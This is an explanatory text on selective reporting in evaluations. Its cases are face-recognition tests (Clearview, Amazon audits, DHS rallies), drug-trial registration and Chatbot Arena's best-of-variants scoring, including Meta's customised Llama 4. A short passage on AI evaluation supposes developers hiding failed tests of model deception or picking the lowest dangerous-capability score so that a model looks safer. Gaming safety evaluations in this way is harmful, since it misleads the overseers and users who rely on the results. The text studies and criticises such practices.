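### Clearview AI's late entry

Clearview AI built a face search engine from photographs it collected from social media and other websites. In January 2020, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Clearview had no NIST result at the time. It had instead chosen its own test, in which a three-person panel searched for 834 American legislators and reported 100 percent accuracy. Clearview said it had followed the method of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, but the ACLU rejected the comparison.

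Clearview submitted its algorithm to NIST in 2021. The algorithm ranked in the top ten of more than 300 in the one-to-one test and did well in the one-to-many test a few weeks later. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Clearview among the top-scoring vendors. Anyone who had followed Rank One's rule and taken Clearview's earlier absence as proof of a poor algorithm would have been wrong.

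The result showed that Clearview could build a matching algorithm as good as those of the leading companies, but not how often its product identified the wrong person. By 2021 the company claimed to have more than 10 billion photographs, while the largest database in NIST's one-to-many test held 12 million people. A larger database is more likely to include a stranger who resembles the person being searched for.

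Arithmetic by Grother and colleagues shows how false matches increase with the size of the database. If an agency searches a database of 12 million for people who are not in it, and sets the software so that only one search in 400 produces a false positive, the software makes about one false match in every five billion comparisons of two faces. At the same setting, each search of 10 billion photographs would produce about two false matches. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the software compares the photograph with each entry separately, and some programs do not. A user could require a closer match to reduce false matches, but even the most accurate algorithms in NIST's test then missed many more of the people who were in the database.

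NIST tested the software that Clearview submitted in 2021, but police had been searching with earlier versions since at least 2019. A good score in 2021 cannot show that those earlier searches were reliable.

### Testing products without permission

Researchers could test Amazon's publicly available face analysis service without the company's consent, meaning that Amazon had not requested or approved the test. Anyone with an account could send photographs to a commercial service like this and record the results.

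For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They used the photographs to test services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

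*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, described a second test, run in August 2018 with the same photographs. It covered the three companies from *Gender Shades* and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
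| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon's service made 110 mistakes on the 1,270 faces. Of these, 85 were on the 271 darker-skinned women and none were on the 385 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the overall error rate of 8.7 percent would not have known how unevenly the errors were distributed.

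Amazon and Kairos, the two newcomers, did about as badly in 2018 as Microsoft, Face++ and IBM had done in the first audit. Those three had released new versions in between, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. The natural explanation is that the first audit put public pressure on them to fix the problem, while Amazon and Kairos had faced no such pressure.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but thin. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The three audited companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, and could have improved on those more than on faces in general. Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the two additional companies at random from all sellers of face analysis. The comparison does show that a serious fault known to exist in three products also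 existed in two that nobody had publicly checked, but it doesn't show how common the fault was among the rest.

Wood objected on Amazon's behalf that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is, and that the police use Rekognition to recognise people. He added that the researchers had not used the latest version. Amazon's own test of the newer version, on more than 12,000 images, had found no significant difference in gender accuracy between ethnic groups. Amazon also compared photographs of members of parliament with a public set of a million faces, and reported no false matches at the 99 percent confidence setting that it recommended to police.

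The first objection is correct but limited. A service can be bad at guessing gender and good at matching faces, so the 31 percent figure does not estimate how often Rekognition would misidentify a suspect. In a 2019 open letter, dozens of AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. NIST's study later that year found large demographic differences in matching as well, but not in every algorithm, so neither side could infer from it how Rekognition would have performed.

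The ACLU had already tried the matching task in July 2018, when it used Rekognition to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The service wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence setting at its default of 80 percent, which was too low for police work. The strength of that reply depends on police using a higher setting, and the sheriff's office in Washington County told the news site Gizmodo in early 2019 that it did not use a confidence threshold at all.

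Amazon's complaint about the version tested reflects a real limit of testing without a company's consent. Testers get the version on sale that day, and the company can replace it before they publish. But customers that day get the same version, whereas a prototype prepared for NIST may differ from what customers get. The two kinds of test are complementary for a buyer because NIST could measure matching on millions of photographs that no outside researcher could obtain, while the audits could cover companies that had declined to take part in NIST's tests.

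### Results under false names

The US Department of Homeland Security has tried a different way to get companies to take part. It reports their results under aliases, so a bad score won't appear next to a company's name. Since 2018 its science office has held Biometric Technology Rallies, in which volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint at a test site in Maryland. The rallies test cameras and matching software together, whereas NIST tests only the software, using stored photographs.

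Aliases should reduce the selection effect that arises when companies choose whether to enter. If weak companies stay away because they fear failing publicly, an alias removes much of their reason to do so, and the results can describe the field better. In the 2020 rally, the median combination of camera and software identified about 93 percent of volunteers without face masks and 77 percent of those with them. An airport planning for a pandemic can use those figures without knowing the vendors' names.

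An aliased record is much less useful to a buyer choosing between vendors. If companies may reveal their own aliases, those with good results can advertise them while the others keep quiet. A buyer then cannot tell a company that did badly from one that never entered, as in Dye's model. The department gets a fuller record, but the results buyers can link to a company are as selectively disclosed as before.

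The department now seems ready to give vendors less anonymity. It also runs Remote Identity Validation Rallies (RIVR), which test software that checks identity documents and selfies and tries to detect deepfakes. Singal (2026) reported in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the department plans to name vendors in the third round. This may show how much anonymity had encouraged companies to take part. The department knows which company was behind each alias, so it will be able to tell whether vendors that did poorly in the second round are missing from the third. Outsiders will be able to compare only the number of entrants and the spread of their scores, and harder test material could change the scores even if the same companies return.

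## What did compulsory registration change in drug trials?

Nobody can calculate how much NIST's averages would change if every seller of face recognition took part, because the missing results do not exist. Drug trials are a rare case where a similar calculation is possible, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, holds the results of trials that never appeared in a medical journal.

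A company that wants to use a trial to win approval must register it with the FDA and submit the protocol, which is the plan for collecting and analysing the data. It must later report the results from the planned methods and give FDA statisticians the raw data to reanalyse. The company can't quietly drop a trial that went badly or replace the planned analysis with a more flattering one.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

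Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles on the same trials. They collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched databases and reference lists for an article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline for a reply.

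For each article, the researchers checked the first drug-placebo comparison it reported against the FDA's verdict. They called a trial questionable if the FDA had judged it neither positive nor clearly negative, for instance because the drug missed its main target but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
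|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials described in published articles, 48 (94 percent) seemed to show that the drug worked. In the FDA's files, the share was 51 percent. Trial size does not explain the gap, since the median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished trial had 146.

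The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked, though less dramatically. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations so that results from different depression scales could be compared. The average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's files and about a third larger, 0.41, in the journals.

By their figures, roughly 0.06 of the extra 0.10 came from leaving out the unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from the way the articles presented the published ones. In the FDA's data, the drugs' advantage averaged 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the articles' presentation raised it to 0.41. The formula from the ten-system example also gives the first increase, since the unpublished trials had 27 percent of the patients and an average 0.22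 lower than the published ones, and 0.27 × 0.22 is about 0.06.

The second step came largely from outcome switching. A trial's protocol names a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked. In 11 trials the drug showed no significant benefit on that measure, but the article highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine of the 11 articles left out the original outcome, so readers could not have noticed the change.

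How much this matters depends on the question, as it did with the ten AI systems. Articles in the journals correctly showed that antidepressants beat placebo on average, but they greatly overstated how often antidepressant trials succeed. They were also a poor guide to choosing between drugs, because the amount by which they exaggerated a drug's effect ranged from 11 to 69 percent.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or editors had rejected them. Their sample also included only FDA-approved drugs at approved doses, so the study gives no estimate for drugs that failed to win approval.

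### What a registry entry makes visible

Incomplete reporting could also hide harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit for suppressing trial results which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Doctors who read only the journals could miss such results even if the FDA had them on file. A public registry was meant to give everyone part of the information the FDA already had.

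Researchers register a study by making a public entry before it begins, so that others can notice if the result never appears. The US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. An entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who can take part and where, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The registry assigns the trial a number, and the researchers later post their results under that number.

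The entry makes two kinds of checks possible:

- Anyone can look for trials that should have finished but have no results. A missing result now leaves a visible blank, as in a hospital's records.
- Anyone can compare the outcomes in the entry with those in the article. If the entry promised to measure deaths and the article leads with blood pressure, the researchers have some explaining to do.

Someone still has to make these checks, and the timing of registration matters too. Researchers who register a trial after seeing its data disclose that it exists, but they can name whichever outcome turned out best as the primary one.

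Few researchers registered at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would require registration. As *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains, from 2005 researchers had to register a trial before enrolling participants if they wanted to publish it in one of those journals. The registration rate rose by 73 percent in five months. The editors had no legal power, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals. The rule could not make anyone publish a disappointing result, because exclusion from the journals did not matter to a company that never meant to publish.

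The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. It also required their sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for the trials, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not a journal published them. Results are normally due within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome.

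For years the law had little force. Regulations spelling out the duties came only in 2016, and according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the requirement effectively applied to trials due after January 2018. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the requirement also covered trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

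### Did the published record improve?

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files held 30 trials, 15 positive and 15 negative. All the positive trials were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials were published as negative, compared with about one in ten of the older negative trials. Six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that presented them as positive.

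By this count, 17 of the 24 trials in the journals (71 percent) looked positive, compared with a true share of 50 percent. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, so the exaggeration had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but this restriction makes the journals look better because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

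In the follow-up's list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials had a registry number. Six of these were published openly as negative, and the other two were the pair in the combined article. Only one of the seven negative trials without a number was published. Registered negative trials were thus published more often, but registration did not prevent researchers from presenting a failure as a success.

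These numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could account for much of the pattern. The 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues concludes that the new rules probably played a major role in the improvement, but it also points to lawsuits and research that had embarrassed the industry. The 2008 study was part of that research, so some companies may have become more open because they knew someone could check.

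### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change in another field. It examined 55 expensive trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

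Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and present the best result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several of them:

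- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug has more trouble beating an effective treatment than beating a placebo. But 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo.
- **Industry money.** Companies helped pay for or supplied drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. That should have made positive results more common.
- **Unpublished failures.** Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and hiding failures would have made the record look better, not worse.
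- **Better ordinary care.** Heart patients now get better treatment outside trials, which leaves less for a new drug to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the decline.
- **More government control.** The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. It may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

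The trials' dates also make it harder to credit the registry with the result. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some as early as 1991. Their researchers registered them before publication, but many must have done so well after the trial was under way. For these trials, registration probably recorded a primary outcome that the protocol had already fixed.

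Very large trials in general also tend not to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The later heart trials favoured the treatment less often than that, but the earlier ones did so far more often, which is at least consistent with some selective reporting of favourable outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. The antidepressant studies are stronger evidence of selective reporting because they compare published trials with the FDA's record of the same trials, while the heart study compares different trials from different decades.

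### Registered, reported, punished

A trial can be registered without its results being posted on the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 percent of them in advance but posted results on the registry for only 46 percent. When journal articles and conference presentations are included, 81 percent had reported results somewhere within five years. A lack of results on the registry therefore often did not mean that the results were hidden.

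*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report results under the US law, 41 percent had met the one-year deadline and 64 percent had reported at any time. Delays have continued since. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to post results was longer than the year the law allows.

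Europe has a similar one-year rule, and recent figures on compliance differ widely. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, mentions an academic study which found that half of drug trials in Europe were breaking the law. The European Medicines Agency reported later in the year that fewer than 10 percent of trials due to report were missing results. Both figures could be right, because a sponsor that posts its results late has broken the law, but the results are no longer missing. Some uploaded documents also lack basic outcome data, and Bruckner writes that regulators do not seem to check for this.

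Drug companies often report more reliably than public institutions. Of the trials completed in France in 2021, 69 percent of private-sector trials had results in registries within three years, compared with 21 percent of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). French public hospitals may have had fewer staff assigned to post results and less to fear from a regulator. It seems unlikely that they had more to hide than drug companies.

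Gaps in the law also leave results missing. As of October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished more than 395 days earlier but had no summary results there. US law required results for only four of them. The universities had registered the rest without any legal duty to post results on that registry.

Punishment is even rarer. The FDA first sends a private warning called a Pre-Notice letter. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the agency can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. After that, the FDA can seek a fine. CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* gives the maximum as $10,000 per violation, plus potentially another $10,000 for each day until the sponsor corrects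 it.

By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the FDA could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines, but in July 2026 its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines and eight notices, the earliest from April 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent further letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October.

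The few notices seem to have worked. When the FDA had issued only five, UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that they had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. UAEM petitioned the agency to publish its Pre-Notice letters too, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). Without those letters, outsiders can't tell how often a private warning is enough, so the public record of enforcement also has a selection effect.

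The FDA gets nearly complete information before approval because a company cannot sell its drug without providing it. Once a drug is on sale, the agency has less leverage. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the follow-up studies the FDA lets companies do after approval are behind schedule or overdue. However, research described in RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, found that companies had eventually completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the approved drugs that had them, and had published most of the results.

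Even without fines, registration lets outsiders count the trials whose results are missing. The FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, so the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built a public tracker that ranks sponsors. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for this kind of audit and for holding individuals accountable. Nobody could have built such a ranking from journals alone, because an unpublished trial would not have counted against its sponsor.

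### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer resembles a drug company in the ways that matter most for selective reporting. It pays for many of the tests of its own product, learns the results first and gains from good ones. The antidepressant trials show that these conditions can produce a public record in which almost every trial looks successful, even when statisticians and journal editors check the articles.

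Registration could help with the same two problems in AI. Suppose a developer announces in advance that it will run five tests of whether a model deceives users, and names the score that will count as failure in each. If its launch report covers only three, readers know that two are missing. If it reports an average where it had promised the worst case, they can see that it changed the measure. Readers would be much less uncertain about whether a result exists, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

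A drug stays the same for decades, but a developer can change an AI model every week. Paroxetine sold today has the same active ingredient as in the trials of the 1990s, so a late result is still useful. If an AI developer had a year to report, its results might describe a model that nobody uses any more. A registry entry would have to identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and results would have to be due within days or weeks.

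An AI test is also much easier to rehearse than a drug trial. A large drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, so a company can't cheaply run it in private first to see how it will turn out. A developer can often run an automated test in an afternoon. It could run ten tests privately, then register the five that went well as if it had not yet run them. A rule to prevent this would have to cover informal tests too, but developers run so many of these during training that the important entries could be hard to find. A test that an outsider designs and keeps secret until it is run would be much harder to rehearse.

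AI evaluation has no close equivalent to the editors' rule either. Medical researchers need journals for their careers, and drug companies use journal articles to persuade doctors. An AI developer can announce its results on its own website, and millions of people may use the model before any journal could review it. Customers or governments could refuse to rely on unregistered tests, but they would have to agree to do so.

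The largest difference is that no regulator holds a complete file on AI models. CAISI and AISI test some models, but they do not receive every in-house result with the raw data, as the FDA does for the trials behind a drug application. Without such a file, nobody can repeat Turner and colleagues' calculation for AI. The 32 percent exaggeration they found cannot be applied to AI, where the exaggeration could be larger or smaller and could vary by type of test.

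Some AI results are also dangerous to publish, unlike the news that an antidepressant failed. A detailed report on how testers got a model to explain how to produce a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Leaving out the method solves only part of the problem, because an attacker could still learn which model to try from a statement that one model failed where its rivals passed. A government agency could keep such results confidential, but outsiders could then check the developer's public claims against them only if the agency later released them, as the FDA did with its reviews of antidepressants.

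## How much does picking the best of several submissions raise a score?

A developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena. The Arena's ratings follow simple statistics, so we can work out how much of a best score is likely to be luck.

LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) in May 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The votes produce a public ranking. Billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on that ranking, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

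### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β of B − β of A))

The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which one unit of β equals about 174 points. A model rated 20 points above another should win 53 percent of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win 64 percent. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

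A rating's standard error is roughly how far chance typically moves the rating from its true value. For evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues calculate it as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Under the policy LMSYS (2024) published, the Arena collected votes until the rating settled or the developer withdrew the model, then told the developer the result privately. The leaderboard listed only models that the public could use, so the scores of rejected variants never appeared. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

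Singh and colleagues studied 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. The Arena had removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers looked for them on the site. They collected 5,864 contests from January to March 2025 and asked the models who they were. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

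These counts are approximate because chatbots don't reliably identify themselves. Several of LMArena's own code-named models replied that they were ChatGPT, and the study attributed a few variants to Meta based on only one or two answers. It did not identify another 14 private models. The study also covered the weeks just before Meta launched Llama 4, so other developers may have tested just as heavily at other times.

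The public 2024 policy said that developers could test models privately and withdraw them, but it did not mention that a developer could test dozens of variants of the same model at once. Singh and colleagues' description of the practice as "undisclosed" is therefore only partly right. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants.

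### How much of a best score is luck

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that each have a true rating of 1,200, and the Arena measures each rating with a standard error of 10 points. About two-thirds of the measured ratings will fall between 1,190 and 1,210, but the highest will be about 1,220 on average. If the developer publishes only that one, the published rating will be about 20 points above the variant's true rating on average.

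The expected gain is the standard error multiplied by the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of variants the developer tests.

| Variants tested | Multiplier | Luck with 1,200 votes each | Luck with 3,000 votes each | Chance that the winner's 95% interval misses its true rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 5% |
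| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 points | 5.4 points | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points | 9.8 points | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points | 12.7 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points | 14.3 points | 72% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. With 1,200 votes each, picking the best of ten variants raises the score by about 15 points through luck alone, and adding 17 more variants raises it by fewer than five more points.

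The last column shows why the error bars on a leaderboard offer little protection against selection. A 95 percent interval misses the true rating 5 percent of the time when the developer submits a model once, but about half the time when the developer publishes the highest score from 27 equally good variants.

Singh and colleagues estimate that luck adds 17.7 points to the best score among 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. They use a simpler formula that gives somewhat higher values than the exact figure, which is 14.3. LMArena's own analysis gives about 11. Despite their dispute, the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds.

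The calculation assumes that the errors in the variants' scores are independent. That is reasonable on the Arena, where different visitors judge different variants on different prompts. On a fixed set of questions, similar variants tend to get the same questions wrong, so luck raises the best score less. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score. By the same arithmetic, picking the lowest of several scores would make the model look safer than it is.

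### When one variant really is better

Variants usually differ in quality because developers train them on different data or with different settings, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best measured rating will be about 42 points above the variants' average. Of that lead, 38 points are real and 4 are luck, so a fresh test of the winner would on average show a lead of 38 points. Luck adds less here than it does with identical variants because the variant that scores highest is usually one of the best.

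In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 differing variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for only ten variants, which does not match the main text. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 50 points requires true ratings with a standard deviation of about 26 points. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen this spread arbitrarily. They did not have the private variants' scores, so their figure illustrates what could happen rather than estimating what Meta gained.

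*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers' side, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If a company tries 20 variants and sells the best one, its customers do get a better product. But in another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with weaker models on average tested several and outranked a stronger developer that submitted only one. The ranking of the two products may be correct, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the higher-ranked company is better at building models.

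A variant can also be better at winning Arena votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data, then compared them with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, and the version trained with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5 and 65.9 percent. LMArena replied that an AI judge had scored the answers to the Arena prompts, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. This is a fair objection to applying the result to Arena ratings, but the experiment still shows that training on Arena data can improve a model on one kind of test and not on another.

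### Two live experiments

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

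The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Their reported margins of error imply standard errors of about 11 points, and two such measurements of the same model differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance, but given the margins of error, the true difference could be from about 4 to 72 points. The researchers did not retest the winner with new votes, so the experiment cannot show how much of its lead would have lasted.

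LMArena pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not evidence of different performance. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit chance differences between equally good models by submitting several and picking the best. Ratings in this part of the leaderboard were so close together that a chance gain of 20 points would have moved a model up about five places.

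### The Llama 4 mismatch

Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick when it released the model in April 2025. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that rating put the model above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then found that the version on the Arena was not the one Meta had released.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the downloadable version to the Arena. The customised version had ranked second, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also cautions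 that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted to the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Luck probably had little to do with the customised version's high rating. Its rating has a standard error of about 4 points in the sample ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and at that precision, picking the best of 27 identical variants would raise the score by only about 8 points. Visitors seem to have preferred the customised version's answers, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. More votes on the customised version would have made its rating more precise but would not have revealed this difference. The Arena could check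 the released version within days because Maverick was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters.

### Competitors and organisers

Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion*, including its lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than proprietary ones. Their recommendations could help Cohere, but the paper also had co-authors from universities and a nonprofit institute, and the calculation of how much luck raises a score would come out the same whoever did it.

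The Arena has an interest in good relations with developers because it needs access to their models. In 2024 it said it was funded only by gifts of money, cloud credits and credits for using models.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cohere had never tested a private variant before the study and submitted at least some of the nine for the researchers' experiments. An equal right to submit variants also favours companies that can afford to build dozens over those that can build only two.

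The organisers also said they published scores only for models that developers released, which prevented developers from simply reporting their highest score. Willison was disappointed by this reply, because a developer can still compare all its private scores and release the variant that did best.

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The right-hand column of the table describes the Arena's position, based on two versions of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, dated 30 April) and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and on its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which runs to 26 October.

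| Recommendation | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | No. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models, and they receive the scores privately. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. The Arena can retire a model when, for example, a newer one in the series exists. |
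| Choose models for contests fairly, giving priority to those with uncertain ratings | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments, and the Arena corrects ratings for unequal numbers of contests. |
| List every retired model publicly | Yes. |

Since September 2025, the Arena has also dealt with luck more directly by labeling the scores of models it first tested anonymously "preliminary" until they collect enough fresh votes after release. LMArena's original proposal applied only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and it required 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify a number of votes.

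Fresh votes reduce a lucky gain only gradually if the old votes still count. A variant that gained 12.7 points by luck from its first 3,000 votes would keep about 6 of those points after 3,000 fresh votes and about 3 after 9,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the lucky gain at once. The Arena does not state in its policy whether it does this, but it has restricted ratings to recent votes before. In July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

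Another new rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is publicly available must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. However, the April 2026 policy let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for tests of public models, so a ranked model could still behave differently from the one customers used.

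The Arena has not adopted the most important recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores. NIST already applies a similar rule in its face recognition tests. On the Arena, the rule would let readers count a developer's attempts, much as a trial registry lets them count missing trials. A limit on variants would do less by itself. Picking the best of three equally good variants, with 1,200 votes each, still raises the score by 8.5 points, and a developer limited to three at a time could test 27 in nine rounds.

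A ban might also lead developers to stop bringing rough early versions to the Arena, because every poor score would become permanent. Visitors, who enjoy trying models before release, would then have fewer to try. Choosing the published variant at random would remove the boost from luck without exposing the other scores, but it would also give up the real gain from choosing the best variant.

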